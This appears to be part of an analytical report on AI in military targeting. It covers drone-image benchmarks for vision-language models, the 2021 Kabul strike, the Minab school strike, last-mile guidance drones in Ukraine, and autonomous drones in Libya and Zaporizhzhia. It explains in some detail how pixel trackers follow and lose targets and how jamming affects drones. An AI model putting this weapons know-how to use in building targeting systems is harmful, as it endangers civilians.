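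Extra training has helped unevenly. Wu and colleagues trained a general model with eight billion weights further on drone images. Its score for recognising objects rose from 84.1 to 95.7 per cent, close to the human level. Its score on headings and positions rose from 36.4 to 50.9 per cent, but its score on situations rose only from 68.3 to 70.6 per cent. The model evidently learned much more about how things look from above than about what people do.

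An army also cannot assume that adding a second camera will make a model more accurate. Dai and colleagues gave models two views of the same scene and asked about intent. GPT-4o answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly from the ground view alone, but 57 per cent when it also had the aerial view. One model gained 22 points from a second aerial view, but most gained nothing or did worse.

The tests make the models look better than they are in one respect, because every question has a correct answer among the options, the one that the visible evidence supports best. When reviewers disagreed about a question, Wu and colleagues kept it only if a panel unanimously agreed on the answer. This is sensible for a test of vision, but it removes the pictures that are hardest to judge when the decision is whether to kill. The review would exclude a picture of the farmer with a rifle, because the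 panel could not tell from the image whether he was a fighter.

In those cases the right answer is that the picture is inconclusive, and a weapon should hold fire. A high score on Drone-PUR would not show that a model gives this answer when it should. The human scores show that people agree with one another about scenes in which the evidence is visible, not that they can see who is a civilian.

Vision-language models now supply some of the context that older recognition models ignored, when that context is visible in the picture. They also accept text, so an army can add facts from elsewhere, such as that a village has not been evacuated. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested this with intelligence reports, some of which would be old or wrong.

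### What fits on a small drone

A drone needs a radio link to send its pictures to a large model in a data centre. If the enemy jams the link, the drone has only its onboard computer. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a computer can now run a vision-language model. The model had one billion weights and ran on a DJI M30T, a commercial quadcopter, where it produced a new set of 12 waypoints ten times a second. An operator typed an instruction that named one or two landmarks, and the drone then flew without further help.

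The model succeeded in 48 of 100 real flights. That rate would be poor for a delivery service, but it is a considerable achievement for a model trained only on computer-generated scenes. In the simulator, it reached its goal in 63 per cent of attempts in places used for training and 53 per cent in new ones. The three figures are not strictly comparable because the simulator and real flights used different definitions of success, but they decline as conditions move further from those in training, as expected under distribution shift.

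The small model also did well at describing what it saw. Liu and colleagues call its perception broadly comparable to that of GPT-5.5, a far larger system that does not run on a drone. It correctly located objects from descriptions 67.1 per cent of the time, against 61.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, and its distance estimates were off by 47 metres on average, against 53. Its training included questions of the same kinds, which GPT-5.5's presumably did not. The questions covered colours, descriptions, distances, spatial relations and the location of objects, but not people's intentions.

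Wu and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much judgement a drone would lose by carrying its own model. The smallest model in one family they tested has two billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it needs about four gigabytes of memory, which a small onboard computer can provide. The largest has 235 billion weights and needs about 470 gigabytes. The small model scored 60.0 per cent on inferring situations, and the large one scored 71.2 per cent. The best model they tested, which they could reach only over the internet, scored 78.7 per cent.

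## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

In tests, people interpreted drone images far better than models did, but real video may not show enough for people to interpret it correctly. On 29 August 2021 American analysts watched an aid worker drive around Kabul for eight hours. They concluded that he was about to attack the airport, but he was taking water home. Their commander ordered a missile strike that killed him and nine members of his family. The strike involved no autonomous weapon.

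The US was evacuating people through Kabul airport after the Taliban took the city. Three days before the strike, an attack there killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of the main inquiry (CIVCAS means civilian casualties). General Frank McKenzie, who led the command responsible, said that before the strike his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in 36 hours about further attacks (briefing transcript, U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of the intelligence conflicted, and a white Toyota Corolla came up in it repeatedly.

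### Eight hours of video

As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 in the morning. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for Nutrition and Education International, a Californian charity that owned the car. His boss had phoned at about 8:45 and asked him to pick up a laptop, according to a *New York Times* investigation (2021).

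The drones followed the car for the rest of the day. In the table, the times and most of the watchers' conclusions come from McKenzie's briefing. Most of the last column comes from the newspaper's reporters, who visited the scene, and from later military reviews.

| Time | What the video showed | What the watchers concluded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men get out at the compound and a third gives them a bag | Contact with Islamic State planners | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop |
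| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs at another compound | Possibly a delivery of supplies by a cell leader | They were at the charity's office |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the boot at the same compound | They were loading explosives | They were probably loading water canisters |
| All day | The car makes many stops | The route was suspicious | Ahmadi was running errands and dropping off passengers |
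| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard and a man approaches it | The man was a co-conspirator | Ahmadi had come home |
| 16:53 | A fireball follows the missile | The car had contained explosives | A propane tank had probably caught fire |

The car spent nearly five of the eight hours parked at two sites with offices, as one would expect on a working day. According to the NZ Herald, commanders did not know that one of the sites was the charity's headquarters. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that analysts called the car's route erratic and cited the "careful handling and size" of the packages as a sign of explosives, though people also handle heavy canisters of water carefully.

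The courtyard was about three kilometres from the airport, the closest the car had come all day. McKenzie said the team fired while the car was parked, and set the missile to explode inside it, to reduce the danger to civilians. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, his 20-year-old son, a 30-year-old cousin and seven children aged two to 16.

Officials at first said that large secondary explosions indicated that the car had carried explosives. On 1 September the most senior US officer, General Mark Milley, called the attack a "righteous strike" (Romo 2021). Khan found that analysts had concluded within three hours of the strike that the missile had killed children. McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on 17 September.

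### How the watchers became convinced

The Air Force Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved. He concluded that those involved had sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat. He found no violation of the law of war, and blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of the computer bag, which was ordinary luggage seen by watchers who were expecting a bomb.

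A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that after the stop at the suspect compound there was one chance in ten that the Corolla was the attackers' car, or odds of 1 to 9. The team then saw four more things: the jugs, the loading, the winding route and the man in the courtyard. If the watchers thought each was three times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver, they would multiply the odds by three each time:

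1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 per cent chance that the car belonged to the attackers. But if an aid worker on his errands is just as likely to do each of the four things, each factor should be one, and the chance is still 10 per cent. Long surveillance can make this error worse, because every ambiguous event adds another factor. The team watched Ahmadi for eight hours and may have become more certain without learning much about him.

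The intelligence reports probably contributed too. About when the men unloaded the jugs, a report arrived that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies. There were 60 reports to compare against a full day of driving, so some coincidence was likely. If each report had an independent 5 per cent chance of matching something an innocent driver did, the chance of at least one match would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Context from outside the image therefore helps only if it is about the person in the image.

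Some of the intelligence may have accurately described a different car. The next morning the Islamic State fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota in a neighbourhood that Ahmadi had driven through, according to The New York Times' *In US Drone Strike Evidence Suggests No ISIS Bomb*. McKenzie still believed the first compound was linked to the group, because rockets had come from there or nearby.

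### The child on the video

The team thought there were only two adults at the scene. Investigators later found that the footage showed a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," Said told reporters, as quoted by CBS News. The Washington Times (2021) reported that he also said analysts could easily have missed the child.

The watchers had followed the driver all day, but the car reached the courtyard only about two minutes before the missile hit, so they had very little time to check who else was there. According to a headline in Google News' *All coverage*, CNN reported that the CIA warned of children seconds before the impact, but the warning came too late.

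Better recognition software might have helped here, because the child was in the picture. If a 640-pixel camera had the 1-degree lens from the first section, a child 30 centimetres wide would cover about two pixels at five kilometres. A program that checks every frame might notice something that small while the analysts are looking at the car, as Maven found a man in the bushes whom human screeners had missed. A Reaper's cameras may well show more detail. According to a note from Utrecht University, the military released only about 25 minutes of the eight hours of video, so outsiders can't easily judge how visible the child was.

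An alert about the child could have saved the family, but it would not have cleared Ahmadi of suspicion. The team might have waited until he drove away and then fired at the car on an empty stretch of road.

### What the video could not show

Correct labels such as "car", "man" and "bag" would not have revealed that Ahmadi worked for a charity. A sharper picture might have shown that the packages were canisters, but not necessarily whether they held water or liquid explosive. Training software on the analysts' labels would have made things worse, because the data would have included water labelled as explosives.

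The Times of Israel's *US drone strike mistakenly targeted Afghan aid worker carrying water* reports that The New York Times used security-camera footage to work out that Ahmadi and a colleague had probably been loading containers of water. The same kind of container was visible in the wreckage of the car. The security camera had recorded information missing from the drone's video, but the strike team was not using that camera.

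The strike is also evidence against relying on human approval as a safeguard. The team watched for most of a day and could have held fire at any point before the launch, yet it misunderstood the situation. People who favour machine judgement can fairly cite such failures, although a machine would not have correctly identified Ahmadi from the same video and reports either.

### A telephone call, local knowledge or more time

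McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but also that there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning a person's habits over a longer period. Both statements can be true, since eight hours is a long time to follow a car but too short to learn that its driver goes to the same office every day. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes a similar point from Said, the Air Force officer, who defended the strike cell by saying that he had weeks to study the data while the team had hours.

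Some checks would have taken only minutes. The car was at the charity's office for almost two hours in the morning and almost two more in the afternoon. In that time someone could have looked up the address, or phoned an aid official to ask whose building it was without mentioning the car. The answer would have given the team an ordinary explanation for the bags and jugs, though it would not have proved Ahmadi innocent, because an attacker can also work for a charity. A call to Ahmadi's employer could also have explained the laptop, but it might have alerted a real attacker.

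Local knowledge would also have helped. Water was scarce in Kabul after the government fell, so people there had good reason to carry it home in canisters. A neighbour could have told the team who lived behind the courtyard gate, including children. But McKenzie said that neither American troops nor anyone working for them was on the ground to assist with the strike.

The case for waiting is less clear. At 40 kilometres an hour the Corolla could have reached the airport in four and a half minutes, and it would have been harder to hit in traffic without killing bystanders. If it had carried a bomb, a delay might have cost many lives. But the gates were closed and drones were overhead, so waiting a few more minutes while the car was in the courtyard might have been an acceptable risk, and the children might have become easier to see. The team also had several hours before the car reached the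 courtyard to find out more about its driver.

Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation and a review of how teams check for civilians. A team could apply the first recommendation by having someone explain each observation on the assumption that the driver is innocent. That person would need information from outside the video, such as the addresses of aid organisations. Said's full report is classified, as is a later evaluation by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022).

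### The school in Minab

The strike on the Iranian school in Minab was a different kind of error because the decisive facts were visible from above, whereas in Kabul they were missing from the drone video. Besides the dividing wall, a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

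An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Staff later entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so this account depends on unnamed officials who took part in it. Besides the outdated intelligence, they describe pressure to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Central Command's civilian protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school. The newspaper reports that two missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian officials have given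 totals of 168 to 180. Washington had not confirmed those totals when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* appeared in March.

The officials also blame excessive reliance on Maven's artificial intelligence. Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it's unclear why they expected this. The system had also cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left people fewer chances to notice a mistake. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

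The known error was a human one, an outdated entry in a database. The evidence does not show that image recognition mistook the school for a military building. Maven may have contributed by speeding up the process and giving its users false confidence, but the published accounts do not establish how much it influenced the choice of target. United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

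Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that looks for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule out a target. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that the function had already found some anomalies. It could prevent another strike like Minab if it can search all the relevant records. In 2019 the analyst's warning was in a system that the targeting database could not reach.

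## Drones in Ukraine that hold a target chosen by a person

The team in Kabul had video of its target until the missile hit, but many drone pilots in Ukraine lose video before impact because a jammer near the target drowns out the radio signal. Their usual weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small quadcopter loaded with explosives that a pilot steers into the target while watching video from its camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in March 2025, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres.

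One morning in 2025, a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa tried to attack warehouses near the Russian border, where an enemy drone team seemed to have moved in. Jammers stopped his first two drones, which were ordinary models. *In Ukraine, a New Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones Is Being Born* (Chivers, 2025) describes the third attempt, with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa's navigator compared the drone's pictures with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee dived by itself. It lost the signal on the way down but still hit the outer wall and exploded. It is unclear whether the blast hurt anyone.

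In last-mile guidance, software steers a drone onto a target that a person has already chosen. Both armies now use it routinely, although drones under full human control were still far more common in 2025 and caused most of the wounds.

### How a drone follows an object

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a small module called Underdog that fits onto other manufacturers' drones. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, places a square cursor over an object on the screen and checks it in an enlarged window. He then selects "pixel lock" and can take his hands off the controls. The first modules could complete an attack from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025.

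In the simplest kind of tracker, the software stores a patch of pixels around the spot the pilot picked. When the next frame arrives, it tries the patch in many nearby positions and adds up the squared differences in brightness at each one:

D = Σ (new pixel − stored pixel)²

The tracker takes the position with the smallest D as the object's new position, and the drone turns to keep it in the middle of the picture. Suppose the patch is three pixels with brightness 20, 90 and 30, and the bright one is the cab of a truck. In the next frame the truck's pixels are 24, 85 and 35, so D is 16 + 25 + 25 = 66. A piece of empty road with pixels of 25, 20 and 24 has a D of 4,961, so the tracker keeps following the truck.

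Then the truck drives into shade, its pixels fall to 10, 45 and 15, and D rises to 2,350. A sunlit post beside the road has pixels of 22, 80 and 35 and a D of only 129, so the tracker moves to the post. Even when the truck has disappeared behind a barn, the tracker still picks a position, because some position always has the smallest D. Engineers can set a limit on D above which the software treats the object as lost, but they then have to decide what a drone carrying explosives should do next.

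Newer trackers are designed to avoid this by recognising the object as well as matching its pixels. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk says his company's module can keep tracking a vehicle through shadows and lines of trees. The company, The Fourth Law, sells it for about $70. The article compares ordinary last-mile guidance to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years.

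### Following an object and choosing one

A tracker can follow an object without identifying it. During a NORDA test, a pilot called Janusz had a drone chase a company car across some fields. When he turned the drone around, the cursor briefly showed that he could lock onto the van he was sitting in. He steered away, but the software would have followed the van just as well as the car.

To choose a target, software has to find the objects in the picture, label them and select one. Some drones can already do the first two. The think tank CSIS describes a module from the company ZIR that detects infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks and can lock on from a kilometre away. CSIS says the recognition range of such software has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. If a pilot then selects one of the marked objects, the pilot is still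 the one choosing the target.

Other Ukrainian drones, called Hornets, can be launched towards a rough area, where they find military targets themselves, as Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. They can look the same as drones with last-mile guidance. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that the airframe, camera and computer may be identical, with only the software different.

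Ukraine's stated policy is that a person decides on every strike. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the country officially has no systems in service that select and attack targets without human involvement. This is hard to reconcile with the Hornet, unless choosing an area and a type of equipment counts as deciding on the strike.

### The reported success rates

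Most of the published figures for last-mile guidance come from people who make it, buy it or use it. The earliest was a prediction by an unnamed official, who told Reuters in 2024 that new drones could hit 80 per cent of their targets (GZERO Media, *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*). Azhnyuk reports the same figure as a preliminary result from one brigade. DroneXL (2026), citing Chivers's investigation, gives a rate of over 70 per cent for Schmidt's drones.

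| Who gives the figure | Pilot only | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% | 80% | Prediction |
| CSIS, 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |
| The Fourth Law | 20% | 80% | Maker's claim for one brigade |
| DroneXL on Schmidt's drones | – | over 70% | Press report |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a pilot who hit 20 per cent of his targets without it, but one who hit 10 per cent would improve at least sevenfold. Highly skilled pilots, who hit 30 to 50 per cent according to the same study, would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the benefit therefore goes to beginners, who can learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day.

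A success rate also depends on which flights people count. If pilots launch 100 drones, get 40 close enough to lock on and hit with 30, the rate is 75 per cent of locks but 30 per cent of launches. The interviewees may have meant the first rate. However, CSIS also says that an attack now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, which suggests that at least some interviewees were counting launches.

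Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) was much less favourable, reporting that neither army was using such drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said quadcopters had trouble getting within range and following moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

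Part of that assessment is now out of date. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a September 2026 trial involving seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts. LB.ua (2026) reports that Brave1, a government body that supports arms makers, called the trial the first test of the technology on this scale under a single scenario.

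Three attempts are too few to measure a success rate. A module that hit half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hit 80 per cent of the time would have about a 90 per cent chance. If all seven modules had hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would have been 6 per cent, so the group as a whole was probably more accurate than that. The ministry's announcement doesn't mention jamming, or a second vehicle that the drone might have hit by mistake.

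The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since January. It doesn't give totals or the number of failed attempts. Ten times as many drones with the same accuracy would produce the same increase, so the figure shows growing use but doesn't measure reliability. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use the function.

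Soldiers who work with these weapons told Chivers that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than a drone flown by a skilled pilot. They can still have a high hit rate. A skilled pilot with a clear signal can fly into the weakest part of a tank, while the software, according to CSIS, will usually hit the tank somewhere. Janusz's test also took place in easy conditions. The car was slow and alone, the sun was out, and no trees or power lines were in the way.

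### Small computers and cheap cameras

A drone that will blow itself up has to be cheap. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that most developers use a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card. A more powerful computer costs more, weighs more and drains the battery faster, which leaves less room for explosives. The Kyiv Independent concludes that a ten-inch drone is far from able to carry a computer that could make life-or-death decisions. That may be changing for better drones, such as the quadcopter that carried OpenFlyV2's small vision-language model.

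The camera matters as much as the computer. With a 30-degree lens, each pixel of the 640-pixel camera from the first section would cover 0.42 metres at 500 metres. A seven-metre armoured vehicle seen from the side would be about 17 pixels long, and a standing person about one pixel wide. A module that passed the September test might therefore be unable to find a soldier at the same distance.

### Between the lock and the impact

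The pilot supplies the reason for the attack. At the warehouses, a surveillance drone had picked up signs of the enemy team, other soldiers had passed this on, and two men had checked the building against a map. None of this information was in the patch of pixels that the Bumblebee followed. If the information was wrong, as it was in Kabul, the software could not detect the error.

The pilot's judgement also dates from the moment he locks onto the target. Chivers gives the top speed of small attack drones as 70 miles an hour, or 31 metres a second, so a drone takes at least 16 seconds to fly 500 metres and a little over a minute to fly 2,000. The pilot can still intervene while the radio link lasts. Janusz took back control just before impact each time, but nobody was jamming him. A jammer with a radius of 200 to 300 metres would remove that option for the last six to ten seconds at top speed.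 Ukrainian jammers can remove it too. CSIS cites the head of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that they often interfere with their own side's drones.

A soldier might drop his rifle and raise his hands in the seconds before impact. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered, so a drone's camera may be the only way for a soldier to show that he is surrendering. With the 30-degree lens, an arm ten centimetres thick would not cover two pixels until the drone was 60 metres away, two seconds before impact. By then the pilot has probably lost the link to the drone. Even if the link holds, CSIS puts the signal delay at two to three seconds, so the pilot would see the gesture too late.

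If a civilian steps out next to a truck that the pilot has locked onto, only a few pixels change at the edge of the image patch that the drone is tracking, and it flies on. The truck may also leave the place where the pilot locked on and judged the danger to bystanders. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck covers a kilometre in a minute, which could take it from an empty road into a village street before the drone hits it.

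Armies have long accepted something similar with artillery. A shell can be in the air for most of a minute, and nobody can call it back if the men below surrender. It lands roughly where the gunner aimed, so he can assess that spot before firing, while a drone can follow its target to a place nobody has assessed. But the drone carries much less explosive and usually hits what it is following.

There is some evidence that these drones can lose a target after locking onto it. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In a Ukrainian demonstration that the Kyiv Independent attended, rain blurred the camera of a drone looking for a parked car and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually found the car.

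Neither of these mistakes hurt a bystander, as far as the accounts show. CSIS, Chivers and the Institute for the Study of War document no case in which a drone killed a surrendering soldier or a passing civilian after the pilot had locked onto something else. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the drone sends no more video once the link fails, and the impact destroys its camera. Unless a second drone is filming, often nobody knows what was in front of the first one just before impact. Small Wars Journal notes that fully autonomous drones may also leave no video or operator's log for an investigator to check.

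Both sides also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot keeps his video feed and control until impact. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian company commander as saying that Ukrainian forces were concentrating on these drones. The pilot could still react too late to a surrender, but jamming would not prevent him from calling off the strike.

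### Recognising people

In June 2026 the New York Times reporter Maria Varenikova wrote that SkyFall, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, was among the companies quietly testing software that picks out people (*Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, the Spanish version of her article). SkyFall already uses similar software against Russia's Shahed attack drones. The software marks a Shahed with a green square long before the pilot could have noticed it. The pilot then orders the interceptor to follow the Shahed, and gives a second order to strike.

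*AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a repost of the English text, describes the test with people. Members of the SkyFall team walked around a forest clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers. A drone's targeting system found a colleague with the call sign Forest, locked onto him and waited for the pilot to order it to strike or stand down.

This was a successful test of detection, but the software only had to find a person, so it locked onto Forest even though he was Ukrainian. Varenikova writes that the need for a pilot's order is now an ethical limit rather than a technical one, and that telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones remains a major challenge. SkyFall could already let its drone attack people without a pilot's order, but it could not yet make the drone attack only Russians.

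Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on Ukraine's drone video can tell a tank from a human, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blames the cheap analogue cameras that recorded most of the video. Better cameras would help the software recognise uniforms and equipment, but civilian clothes would still not prove that the person wearing them is a civilian.

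Developers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons, especially if false positives could lead to friendly fire. That danger would remain even if a drone detected people perfectly but could not tell the two sides apart. If it picked a target at random in a wood that held six Russians and four Ukrainians, it would pick a Ukrainian four times in ten.

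Vehicles cause the same problem because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says his software identifies Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty. In his demonstration each vehicle had a percentage above it, and this sounds like a confidence score rather than a measured rate of correct answers. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said the systems he had seen in battlefield tests missed many targets that human pilots could spot, even after training on plenty of footage of Russian tanks.

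Soldiers could wear markings that software recognises. The Institute for the Study of War mentions Russian drones with wings in different colours so that they can recognise one another. A strip of coloured tape on a sleeve might work for people at close range, but mud would cover it and the enemy could copy it. Ukrainian pilots already have a better source than the drone's picture in an application on Delta, their army's shared map, which they use to plan flights and avoid friendly fire. It helps before the drone locks onto a target, provided that friendly troops have reported their positions. After the lock, a drone that has lost its link to the pilot cannot receive a correction.

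## Drones that chose their own targets: Libya 2020 and Zaporizhzhia 2026

If software can choose the target as well as follow it, a drone does not need a link to a pilot. For several years the best-known report of an attack by such a drone came from Libya, where the internationally recognised government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from the east of the country.

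### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives and crashes into its target. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) that monitors the arms embargo on Libya listed it among the weapons that Turkey had sent to the Tripoli government in breach of the embargo. The panel says it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020, two months after the government began an offensive against Haftar.

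In two paragraphs of its report, the panel wrote that large armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons did not need a data connection to an operator to attack, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon carried out any particular attack. The remark about the data connection describes the weapons' programming, not what happened in any particular attack. A drone with last-mile guidance can also finish an attack without a connection, though the word "find" suggests that the panel meant more than that. The panel writes that both kinds of weapon continually harassed Haftar's retreating units, so it evidently believed that the autonomous ones had been used in combat. But neither paragraph describes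 an attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or mentions anyone it killed. The "significant casualties" in the second paragraph refer to Pantsir air defence systems, which faced both kinds of weapon.

Some news reports went further than the panel's two paragraphs. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* added possible deaths in its headline and dated the drone's use to March 2020, when the offensive began. Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021) said the panel had found that Turkey had probably used such a weapon against people for the first time, but the two paragraphs contain no claim that this was the first use.

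In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes the more careful claim that weapons "with a fully autonomous mode" have been used offensively in Libya. That would be true even if every operator had left the mode switched off, which is also possible for the Korean sentry guns. Heller adds that it is unclear whether anyone had used Russia's Lancet or Ukraine's Punisher drones fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises their missions.

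Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not whether the drone or its operator chose the target, because the motors and casing are the same either way. To find that out, an investigator needs the drone's software, its records or a witness who operated it. Ukrainian investigators say they have the software in the Zaporizhzhia case.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 24 August 2026 The New York Times published an investigation of a Russian attack seven weeks earlier on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the findings. A group of about six Molniyas, small fixed-wing drones that Russia mass-produces, flew into the city without transmitting any radio signals. Hindustan Times reports that their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line.

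The drones could stay on course by comparing the view from their cameras with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, the software was meant to search the camera image for the kinds of object it had learned to recognise, then steer the drone towards one. On this occasion it was most likely searching for propane tanks.

One drone hit the wall of an apartment building instead and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

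Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Russian test flights of Molniyas with this kind of guidance apparently began in May, after months of trials with another self-targeting drone, the V2U. Ukrainian officials said the Russians had aimed such drones at fuel pumps, gas tanks and military recruitment centres in the city, according to *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24.

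A drone without a radio link is safe from the jamming that stops piloted drones, and it gives an enemy no signal to trace to the operator. Russia could get both advantages by programming a drone to fly to fixed coordinates, but Digi24 notes that a drone which recognises its target can be more precise. Coordinates may be several metres out, which matters when the warhead is small. They are also useless if the target has moved, but this is rarely a problem with a petrol station's tanks.

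### The evidence that no pilot chose the target

The investigators' findings fit more than one explanation. The drone might have flown to fixed coordinates without using its camera, or used the camera only to navigate to a preprogrammed point. The table compares these explanations with a third, that the software chose a target by its class.

| Finding | Fixed coordinates | Camera used only to navigate | Target selected by class |
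|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Video camera | Not needed | Fits | Fits |
| Small computer with terrain images | Not needed | Fits | Fits |
| Code listing kinds of target | Not needed | Not needed | Fits |

The missing antennas are weak evidence of autonomy, although they attracted a lot of attention. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, likewise calls the missing antennas and the onboard computer only one indication of autonomy.

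The computer proves little by itself either. It was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells to students and start-ups from $249. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons: the Molniya, the V2U, an upgraded Shahed and the S-71M cruise missile. These may not all choose their own targets. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* says only that the computer in the Shahed "is believed to" support target recognition and guidance in the last part of the flight. An analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine reportedly shoots down Russia's new AI-powered Shahed-136 drone* compares the same hardware to a self-guiding warhead. The computer could also guide a missile to a building that a person had picked from a photograph.

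The best evidence is the code, which Ukrainian specialists could read because nobody had encrypted the module. It showed which types of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. That list would not be enough on its own, because some Ukrainian last-mile modules also label trucks and tanks on the screen, and a pilot then picks one. A drone with no way to contact a pilot has to make that selection itself, so the list and the lack of a link are much stronger evidence together than separately.

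It is less clear which drone the code came from. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was readable. Tom's Hardware writes that investigators recovered readable modules both from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider says the computers came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Reporters photographed the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Drones launched together probably carried the same software, but the Russians were in the middle of a test programme and might have been comparing versions.

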